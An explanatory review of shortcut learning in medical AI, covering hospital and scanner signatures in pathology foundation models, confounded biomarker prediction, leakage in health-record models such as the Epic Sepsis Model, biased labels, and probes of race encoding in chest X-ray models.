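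Suppose the 50 neighbours of a patch divide as follows.

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 22 | 8 |
| Other cancer type | 18 | 2 |

The original index is 30/40, or 0.75, and the PathoROB index is 8/26, or 0.31. A value of 1 on the original index, or 0.5 on PathoROB's, which runs from 0 to 1, means that biology and centre are evenly matched.

Most models' averages are therefore on the biological side, but an average can hide a severe failure on one dataset. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phikon-v2's score of 0.47 is the average of 0.62 on TCGA, 0.77 on oesophageal tissue and 0.02 on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from five Dutch centres. On Camelyon, almost all of the model's informative neighbours matched on the centre instead of on whether the tissue contained a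 tumour. The scanner probably explains much of this, because patches from the three centres that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster in the latent space, while patches from the two centres with other scanners formed separate clusters.

Models with more training data tended to score higher on PathoROB (a correlation of 0.69), and BIFOLD reports that models trained on both images and text reports were among the best. BIFOLD also describes a classifier that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

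### A margin for every image

Grisi and colleagues found a weakness in the PathoROB index. It leaves out patches that have no informative neighbours among their nearest few, so on Camelyon it used only 10–46% of the patches, depending on the model.

Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, searches outward from each patch until it has found five patches of both informative kinds. It then compares the average distances:

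margin = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

Here d₁ is the distance to patches of the same class from other centres, and d₂ is the distance to patches of another class from the same centre. A positive margin means that the patches of the same class are closer. The best median on Camelyon was 0.20, so for a typical patch, d₂ was one and a half times d₁.

Thirteen of the 20 pathology models had positive medians, but all had some patches for which the centre dominated, from 9.2% of patches for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. DINOv2-B, a general model trained on natural images, had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the pathology models, though it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

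The margin adds little for ranking models, because the accuracy with which a simple classifier could identify the centre already predicted the ranking almost perfectly. It is more useful for finding vulnerable patches when a model does well on average. It also predicts some of the accuracy lost to shortcuts. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the centre was increasingly correlated with the diagnosis, and those built on models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. Like the two indices, the margin can be calculated only with a record of where each image came from.

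Individual slides can also have signatures. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from the same Dutch institution, and could identify which slide a patch came from with 81–90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers graded 72–80% of patches correctly when they had trained on other patches from the same slide, and 47–60% when the slide was new. Slides from different patients also differ biologically, so not all of this signal is technical. HistoEncoder, the model that encoded the slide most strongly, was also the best at grading new slides.

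### Adding half a hospital to the training data

In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) measured how far a cancer classifier relies on such signatures by changing which images it trained on. The classifier was trained to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in TCGA slides.

A network trained on images from two centres and tested on images from a third, Asterand, misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinoma images (19%) and 149 of 257 squamous images (58%). When Asterand's squamous images, but not its adenocarcinomas, were added to the training data, errors on the squamous test images fell to 2 of 257, while errors on the adenocarcinomas rose to 198 of 256 (77%). The network seems to have learned to classify images with Asterand's signature as squamous cancer.

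Their measure, the Deceptive Signal, is the change in the error rate for the omitted cancer minus the change for the added one. Here it equals 0.58 − (−0.57), or 1.15, on a scale from −2 to 2. This somewhat overstates the shortcut's effect, because even a model that ignored the signature would improve on squamous images after training on more of them. The rise in errors on the omitted cancer is better evidence of the shortcut, although part of that rise could come from the training set now containing more squamous than adenocarcinoma images.

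The pattern held across different centres and three kinds of network. The average error rate on the omitted cancer rose in all 30 comparisons, by 7 to 57 percentage points. Adding data from a new hospital can therefore make a model worse for some of that hospital's patients if the new data cover only one diagnosis.

### How much fine-tuning repairs

Two projects from 2026 tried to remove the signatures by training existing foundation models further. Filiot and colleagues raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, which means that the share of informative neighbours that matched on the centre fell from 28% to 13%. Before fine-tuning, the main clusters in Phikon-v2's representations of Camelyon patches corresponded to the centre and were unrelated to whether a patch contained a tumour. Afterwards, they corresponded to tumour status and were almost unrelated to the centre,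 although the fine-tuning data included none of these centres.

Filiot and colleagues released two of the models but did not describe their training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents an open method, SPECTRA. It uses a public dataset of 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners, so each tissue location is available in 91 versions. In each training step, the model is given a patch in one version and has to find the same location among 900 patches in another. All 900 share the same stain and scanner, so the model has to identify the match from the tissue.

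The table gives the PathoROB index for the five models that both projects fine-tuned.

| Model | Before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA raised the scores of its seven models by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the scores levelled off near 0.9. Its developers used the PathoROB index to decide when to stop training, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. However, the models also improved on average at predicting gene activity and classifying slides, which were not used in that decision. For several models, the predicted probabilities became worse calibrated. Fine-tuning worked much less well for some models than for others. In tests by Filiot and colleagues, the original Phikon's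 score on Camelyon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so the centre still dominated there.

Kömen and colleagues tried corrections that do not require retraining the foundation model. They standardised the stain colours in the images and adjusted the representations to remove differences between centres. Even together, these steps did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

The remaining sensitivity may be tolerable for some tasks. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, varied stains and scanners under controlled conditions and found encouraging robustness, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. However, a stable AUROC is not enough to show that the sensitivity is tolerable. The SPECTRA paper cites an experiment in which researchers scanned identical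 slides on different devices. The AUROC hardly changed, but the predicted probabilities shifted, which could move a patient across a treatment threshold.

### When the shortcut is real biology

Correcting for differences in staining and scanners does not remove cues that come from the tumour itself. Researchers hope to save time and laboratory tests by training models to predict biomarkers (molecular properties, such as gene mutations, that guide treatment) from ordinary H&E slides. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such models using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

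Biomarkers often occur together. Colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, frequently have a mutation in the BRAF gene. If MSI changes how the tissue looks, a model can predict the BRAF mutation from those changes without detecting any effect of the mutation itself. The link between MSI and BRAF mutations is real, unlike the link between a scanner and a disease, but it does not hold in every patient. A model that confuses the two could lead to the wrong treatment, because MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy, while BRAF mutations are a target for BRAF inhibitors.

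A model that detected a biomarker directly should do about as well among patients who are alike in other respects as it does overall. Dawood and colleagues therefore tested models within subgroups, such as tumours of the same grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. In their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, they report that the AUROC for TP53 mutations in breast cancer was 0.84 across all grades but about 0.73 within individual grades. They trained a separate model for each grade, so smaller training sets may explain part of this drop. But performance also fell when they tested a single model within subgroups. One TP53 model for endometrial cancer scored 0.83 on all cases and 0.77 on high-grade cases.

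The drop can be much larger in a new group of patients. Another TP53 model scored 0.70 on high-grade endometrial cancers from TCGA and 0.36 on high-grade cases from an outside collection, where it ranked patients worse than chance. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how grade relates to mutation, since TP53 mutations were more common among high-grade tumours in TCGA and less common among those in the outside collection.

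One reviewer suggested that differences between patient populations could explain the results, so the researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis in 717 White patients and found the same pattern. For the oestrogen receptor, which helps determine whether hormone treatment will work, the AUROC was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in the lowest-grade tumours. Training one model to predict all the biomarkers together did not solve the problem.

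For some biomarkers, the models did only slightly better than tumour grade alone, which pathologists already know. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports scores of just over 80% for the models and around 75% for grade. The university calls these figures accuracy, but the study measured AUROC.

Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models should not replace molecular tests but may help in triage, for example by selecting which patients to test first, provided that a laboratory confirms the result. That seems reasonable, because a correlation is enough for triage if it holds among the patients being screened, but choosing a drug requires knowing which of the two biomarkers the patient has.

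### Two devices of the same type

Hospitals may not be able to avoid scanner signatures by buying identical equipment. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four photoacoustic imaging devices of the same model. In this technique, tissue absorbs laser pulses and emits ultrasound, which is detected and used to map haemoglobin and blood oxygen. The devices differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane over the probe, and some had faulty sensors.

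They then used images of 295 people from two of the devices. About half the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The researchers corrected the images for the known faults, which removed most of the visible differences, but a network still identified the device with an AUROC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 even on single squares of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image area. Detecting the disease was much harder than identifying the device, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

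Bender and colleagues varied the correlation between device and disease in the training data to see when a disease model would use this cue. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. If both devices scan the same number of people and half of all the people scanned are ill, that correlation means 62.5% of those scanned on one device are ill, compared with 37.5% on the other. A difference of that size could easily arise between two clinics. At a correlation of 1, the model relied entirely on the device. When the researchers balanced the training data, the model performed about equally well on both devices, although its early layers still encoded which device had taken the image.

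The two devices were the same model but different versions, only one of which had European certification, so some of the difference may come from the version. Even using a single device might not prevent the problem, because its sensors wear out and its software changes. If researchers scan patients first and healthy volunteers a year later, the age of the device could predict who has the disease.

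## Treatment decisions, timing and labels in health records

Health records also contain traces of where the data came from, and most of these come from staff decisions. A record gains an entry when someone orders a test, gives a drug or chooses a diagnosis code, so it describes what staff did as well as the patient's condition. Sicker patients also have more data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthetic services. Patients with a life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. A model could therefore estimate how ill someone is by counting entries, without using any test results.

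### Treatment that hides risk

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home, according to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they treated pneumonia patients with asthma aggressively, often in intensive care, as Caruana (2017) explained in a keynote. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

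Suppose that under ordinary care pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 12% of other patients. Suppose also that all patients with asthma receive intensive treatment, which lowers their death rate to 8%. The recorded death rates are then 8% for patients with asthma and 12% for the others. A model trained on these records correctly predicts what happens to patients with asthma who receive intensive treatment. But if a hospital sends them home because of the 8% prediction, their risk rises to 20% or more.

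Caruana thought a neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have read it from the network's parameters. Even if the researchers had corrected the network for asthma, they would not have known what other harmful patterns it contained.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

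log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + fₖ(last feature)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and b is a constant. Training determines the shape of each function f. The function for age is a curve that one can plot, while the function for asthma, which a patient either has or does not have, is a single number. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. According to Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, these models are often as accurate as far more complex ones.

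In the example above, the asthma term would be −0.45. A doctor reading the list of terms could see that the sign was wrong for deciding whom to send home, and could change the number without affecting the rest of the model. In a neural network, the effect of asthma is spread over many parameters and can depend on every other input.

For patients under ordinary care, the asthma term should be +0.61, but this value can't be estimated from the data if nearly every patient with asthma received intensive treatment. Caruana notes that collecting the missing data would be unethical because it would mean withholding treatment. Experts therefore have to choose the value. Even setting it to zero would underestimate the risk.

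A history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk in the model (Caruana, 2022). Risk jumped at round-number ages, and Caruana says such jumps almost always reflect human behaviour or policy.

An additive model makes such patterns visible, but someone still has to recognise them as misleading. This was easy for asthma because doctors already knew that it makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the records had no column for asthma, the same effect might have appeared under inhaler prescriptions, where it would be harder to interpret.

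### Orders and their timing

A test order can reveal what a doctor suspects before the result arrives. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well orders and results predict survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they used models to predict whether the patient would be alive about three years later. Some models used the result and whether it was abnormal. Others used the hour and day of the week of the test, and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. All of them also used age, sex and race.

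Survival after a white blood cell count, a common test for infection, shows how much the timing can matter.

| When the test took place | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Too low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Too high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Too low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Too high | 95.3% |

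Patients with a normal blood count at 4 am were more likely to die than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors seldom order the test in the middle of the night unless they are worried. Many of the night-time patients were already in hospital, but this explained only part of the difference.

In models based on two consecutive tests, timing or results improved the prediction for 174 kinds of test. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%), though for most kinds of test a model that used both timing and results did best. Having a test ordered could also be associated with higher survival, as it was for cholesterol tests, which these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

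Each of these models used only one kind of test. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model could perform with a full list of what staff had done but none of the findings. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. A bill shows, for example, that a patient had a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result. Their networks received the charges from the first day and basic details about the patient and the hospital. The researchers compared the networks' AUROC with published results for models that had used full records, including notes, vital signs and test results.

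| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be relying on clinicians' own judgments about their patients, and that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims that it can guide individual decisions. This seems a sensible minimum, but the comparison does not show what information the full-record models used. A very ill patient has both more orders and worse results, so two models could reach similar scores from different information. The full-record models also came from only two hospitals, and basic details such as age accounted for most of the performance even without the charges.

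Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that has learned to associate the order with death may still report too high a risk. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why the reported risk is high, which adds more signs of suspicion to the record.

Researchers can make a similar mistake when they study the body. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) recounts that researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. At least part of the rhythm arose because staff had measured sicker patients more often.

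Filling in the missing results does not fully remove this information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) presents a system that estimates any of 39 blood test results missing for a patient before making a prediction. Its developers acknowledge that the prediction model can still partly recover which tests the patient had, and ran control analyses to measure how much this contributes.

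### Leakage and the Epic Sepsis Model

Leakage occurs when the input contains information that exists only because the outcome was already known or happening. For example, if a model predicts death in hospital from the record of the whole stay, its input may include entries from the end of the stay, such as a decision to stop treatment or a transfer to a nursing home, which shows that the patient survived. The model can then score almost perfectly but would be useless at admission, when none of these entries exist. A later section describes a mortality model whose sparse features scored near 1.0 because of leakage.

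Developers can prevent this by choosing the moment when the model will make its prediction and deleting everything recorded later. Choosing that moment is difficult for sepsis because doctors often begin treatment before the patient meets the formal definition, so deleting only what was recorded after that point would leave the treatment in the data.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as a predictor and calculated a new score every 20 minutes throughout a stay. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the outside test described earlier, reported an AUROC of 0.63. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how much of the model's performance came from scores it produced after doctors had begun to act. For each of 77,582 hospitalizations, they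 took the highest score up to a cutoff time, and they varied that cutoff.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also stopping at the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before the first of these orders, the model did no better than guessing.

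Stopping earlier also leaves a model with less data of every kind, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. The earlier cut-off lowered its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's from 0.62 to 0.47. Over half of the Epic model's drop might therefore have happened to any model, and the rest is consistent with reliance on clinicians' orders. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

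Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed earlier criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Counting only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis lowered the new version's AUROC only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites to 0.80 to 0.90. Most of its performance therefore does not depend on scores produced after treatment began. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites before patients met the criteria for sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

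Knowledge of the outcome can also affect which score researchers assign to a patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. They first followed the common practice of giving each patient a single score. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86.

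This method discards any false alarm that a sepsis patient set off more than eight hours before onset, although a doctor would have had to deal with it. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so they had fewer chances to set off a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

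Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85, when they evaluated individual predictions for sepsis within 12 hours. Part of the difference may be because the four health systems they studied had adjusted the model to their own patients, while the Boston hospitals used the standard version.

### Labels that stand in for something else

The sepsis label also depends on what staff did. The definition in the four-system study, known as Sepsis-3, counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis but nobody suspects or treats it, the patient counts as a negative case, and a model that correctly identified the sepsis would appear to have raised a false alarm.

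The timing of the label matters too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert two hours before that label would look early in an evaluation, but it would come five hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics. The first Epic model used a different label, based on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers who tested the model called that label imprecise.

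The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 chose patients for extra care by their predicted spending, so it could pass over Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it chose.

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient, perhaps because Black patients have more trouble reaching a doctor. A programme accepts everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000, so a White patient qualifies with four conditions but a Black patient needs five. If 60 of every 1,000 people in each group have four conditions and 40 have five or more, the programme accepts 100 White patients per 1,000 and 40 Black patients per 1,000, although the two groups are equally ill.

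The model in this example predicts every patient's cost perfectly, so an audit that compared its predictions with the label would find no bias. Removing race from the inputs would not help, because past spending already reflects the difference. An audit can reveal the fault only by comparing the predictions with a separate measure of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues did this and estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

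### When predictions change the next data

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the treatments and outcomes that the hospital later records. Invented numbers illustrate this effect for the hypothetical radiotherapy policy of van Amsterdam and colleagues, described earlier.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and gives all of them radiotherapy. After six months, 70 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group are alive. A model learns these rates and predicts survival of 70% and 40%. The hospital then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Patients with slow-growing tumours still receive it, although it does not improve their survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it, and only 20 in 100 survive.

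When a model has only two possible outputs, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who got the more favorable forecast, and specificity is the share of non-survivors who got the less favorable one.

AUROC before = ½ × (70/110 + 60/90) = 0.65

AUROC after = ½ × (70/90 + 80/110) = 0.75

Twenty more patients have died, and the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. At the 50% threshold, 150 of its 200 forecasts are correct, up from 130.

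A calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived. But if the hospital then retrains the model on the new data, the retrained model will predict 20% and be well calibrated again, and withholding radiotherapy will seem even more justified.

Some real prognostic scores have a similar purpose, such as the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which van Amsterdam and colleagues cite. It is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from excessive treatment. Whether using such a score does harm depends on how well those patients would have responded to the treatment, which the score's AUROC does not measure.

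A model that helps patients can also appear inaccurate. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors respond and prevent 20 of these cases, 20% of the flagged patients develop sepsis instead of 40%, and the model looks less accurate because its alerts led to effective treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might help explain results like the Epic model's AUROC of 0.63. That seems unlikely for the Epic result, since Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 study that reported it had excluded hospitalizations in which the model could have triggered an alert.

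Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simplified setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| New policy | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
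| Treat patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model in this setting is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, using it did not change outcomes. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only where the treatment has no effect. Real hospitals are more complicated because they treat some patients and not others, and other policies change at the same time. They therefore recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

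Predictions can change the label even when they don't change the patient's health. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because the second version was already triggering alerts. However, the rate of sepsis did not change after that version was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. In the Boston study, clinicians did not see the model's predictions, so the model could not have affected their orders.

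### Uses for which these cues are legitimate

Many of these cues are reliable, so ignoring them would waste information. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should model the timing of tests explicitly instead of treating it as noise. Caruana describes the original pneumonia model as correct for an insurer, because an insurer needs to know how many patients with asthma will die under the care they actually receive.

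Planning beds is another such use. Patients with repeated night-time blood tests tend to stay longer, and a manager who wants to know how many patients will still be in hospital next week can reasonably rely on that pattern. It doesn't matter whether the prediction reflects the patient's condition or the doctor's concern, as long as the manager uses it to arrange beds and not to change treatment.

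The usefulness of such a cue depends on whether acting on the prediction would change the process that made the cue predictive. Asthma predicts survival because hospitals treat it as an emergency, so the prediction fails if a hospital uses it to withhold that treatment. The user also has to learn something from the prediction. A bed manager may learn from an antibiotic order that a patient will probably stay longer, but the doctor who wrote the order learns nothing from it. Similarly, a forecast of spending is suitable for setting a budget, but not for deciding who is most ill.

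Even a legitimate use needs regular checks, because routines change. If a laboratory moved its morning round to 4 am, a blood test at that hour would no longer suggest that clinicians were concerned about the patient, and a bed-planning model that relied on the timing of that test would overestimate how long patients stay.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose checking clinicians' decisions by comparing two models. One would estimate a patient's risk from what the doctors did after a scan for blood clots in the lungs, and the other from the scan itself. If the first estimate was low and the second high, either the doctors had missed something or the second model had misread the scan, and someone should look at the scan again.

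## Testing whether a model uses what its representation encodes

A scanner's noise pattern is unrelated to the patient's body. Race, sex and age are harder to judge as cues because they can be related both to how a body looks in an image and to disease risk. Researchers have developed several tests of whether a model uses information that its representation encodes, mostly by studying these three characteristics.

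### Race in X-rays and missed disease

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. On images from other sources, the networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

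Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain how the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks did about as well on X-rays with no recorded disease as on the rest. They could still predict race after a filter had removed so much of the image that no anatomy was visible, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. The researchers could not identify any feature that accounted for the result.

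The finding may not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well but race less accurately, and they did not transfer well to other institutions. They seemed to predict race through characteristics that differ between racial groups in large cohorts.

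An earlier result made race recognition worrying. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often models labelled ill patients "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, a large Boston collection, the rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for White women. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards labelling them healthy, not just less accurate for them. In the NIH collection, however, the most underdiagnosed groups were men and people over 80, although there were few test images from people over 80.

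Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, which disease models are not trained to do. Together, these results therefore do not show that disease models recognise a patient's race and underdiagnose Black patients because of it.

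### What a linear probe measures

To find out whether a disease model encodes race, researchers freeze its parameters, pass each image through it and store the resulting representation. They then train a probe to predict the patient's recorded race from those numbers. A linear probe is usually a logistic regression:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b))

Here z₁ to z_d are the numbers in the representation. Training adjusts only the weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. The researchers then test the probe on patients it has not seen. A high AUROC means some weighted sum of the numbers separates the groups.

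When the AUROC is low, the representation may still encode the information in a combination that no weighted sum can capture but a more flexible probe might find. A high AUROC may reflect another difference between the groups. In CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than the other patients, so a probe for race can gain some accuracy from information about age.

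A probe also needs a baseline, as Glocker and colleagues showed by applying the same probe to four networks. Two were disease models, one of them trained only on White patients. The third was trained only on everyday photographs, and the fourth was untrained, with random parameters. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group in CheXpert from the others.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
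|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random parameters | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Training a network to detect disease therefore added almost no information about race beyond what a network trained on photographs already retained. The probe succeeds mostly because X-rays contain information about race that survives almost any processing.

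### A representation with two axes

Suppose a model describes each X-ray with two numbers. The first is 1 if the image shows the disease and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. The model's final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁ × disease + w₂ × hospital

With weights (1, 0), the hospital has no effect on the score. A probe can still identify the hospital perfectly, because it has its own weights, which can be (0, 1). With weights (1, 0.5), an ill patient scores 1.5 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B, while a healthy patient scores 0.5 at A and 0 at B. If the threshold for a diagnosis is 0.4, the model diagnoses every healthy patient at hospital A as ill. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so we cannot use its accuracy to tell which weights the model has.

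Glocker and colleagues therefore compare a probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

Erasing the hospital information from the representation and checking whether the predictions get worse seems like a better test. A common method subtracts one hospital's average representation from the other's to get a hospital direction, then removes that direction from every patient's representation. If the two hospitals have the same share of ill patients, the direction is (0, 1), and removing it leaves the disease axis unchanged.

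But suppose 80% of the patients at hospital A are ill and 20% at hospital B. The averages are then (0.8, 1) for hospital A and (0.2, 0) for hospital B, and their difference, (0.6, 1), includes part of the disease signal. Erasing the direction of this difference leaves one direction, and each patient has a single position along it.

| Patient | Before (disease, hospital) | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
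| Ill, hospital A | (1, 1) | 0.34 |
| Ill, hospital B | (1, 0) | 0.86 |
| Healthy, hospital A | (0, 1) | −0.51 |
| Healthy, hospital B | (0, 0) | 0.00 |

Before erasure, ill and healthy patients were always at least 1 apart. After erasure, the smallest gap is 0.34, so a classifier would make more errors on noisy images. The AUROC would fall even for a model whose weights had been (1, 0), and a researcher could mistake the fall for evidence that the model had used the hospital.

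### Comparing encoding with subgroup behaviour

Glocker and colleagues asked whether the differences between groups come from the model. They resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. In the original CheXpert test set, the model wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients. In the resampled set, the rate was 20% for both. In MIMIC-CXR, resampling lowered the rate for Black patients from 25% to 21%.

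Much of that gap therefore came from differences in who was in the test set, but a hospital with the original mix of patients would still miss disease more often in its Black patients. Another gap remained after resampling. At the same threshold, the CheXpert model found 72% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

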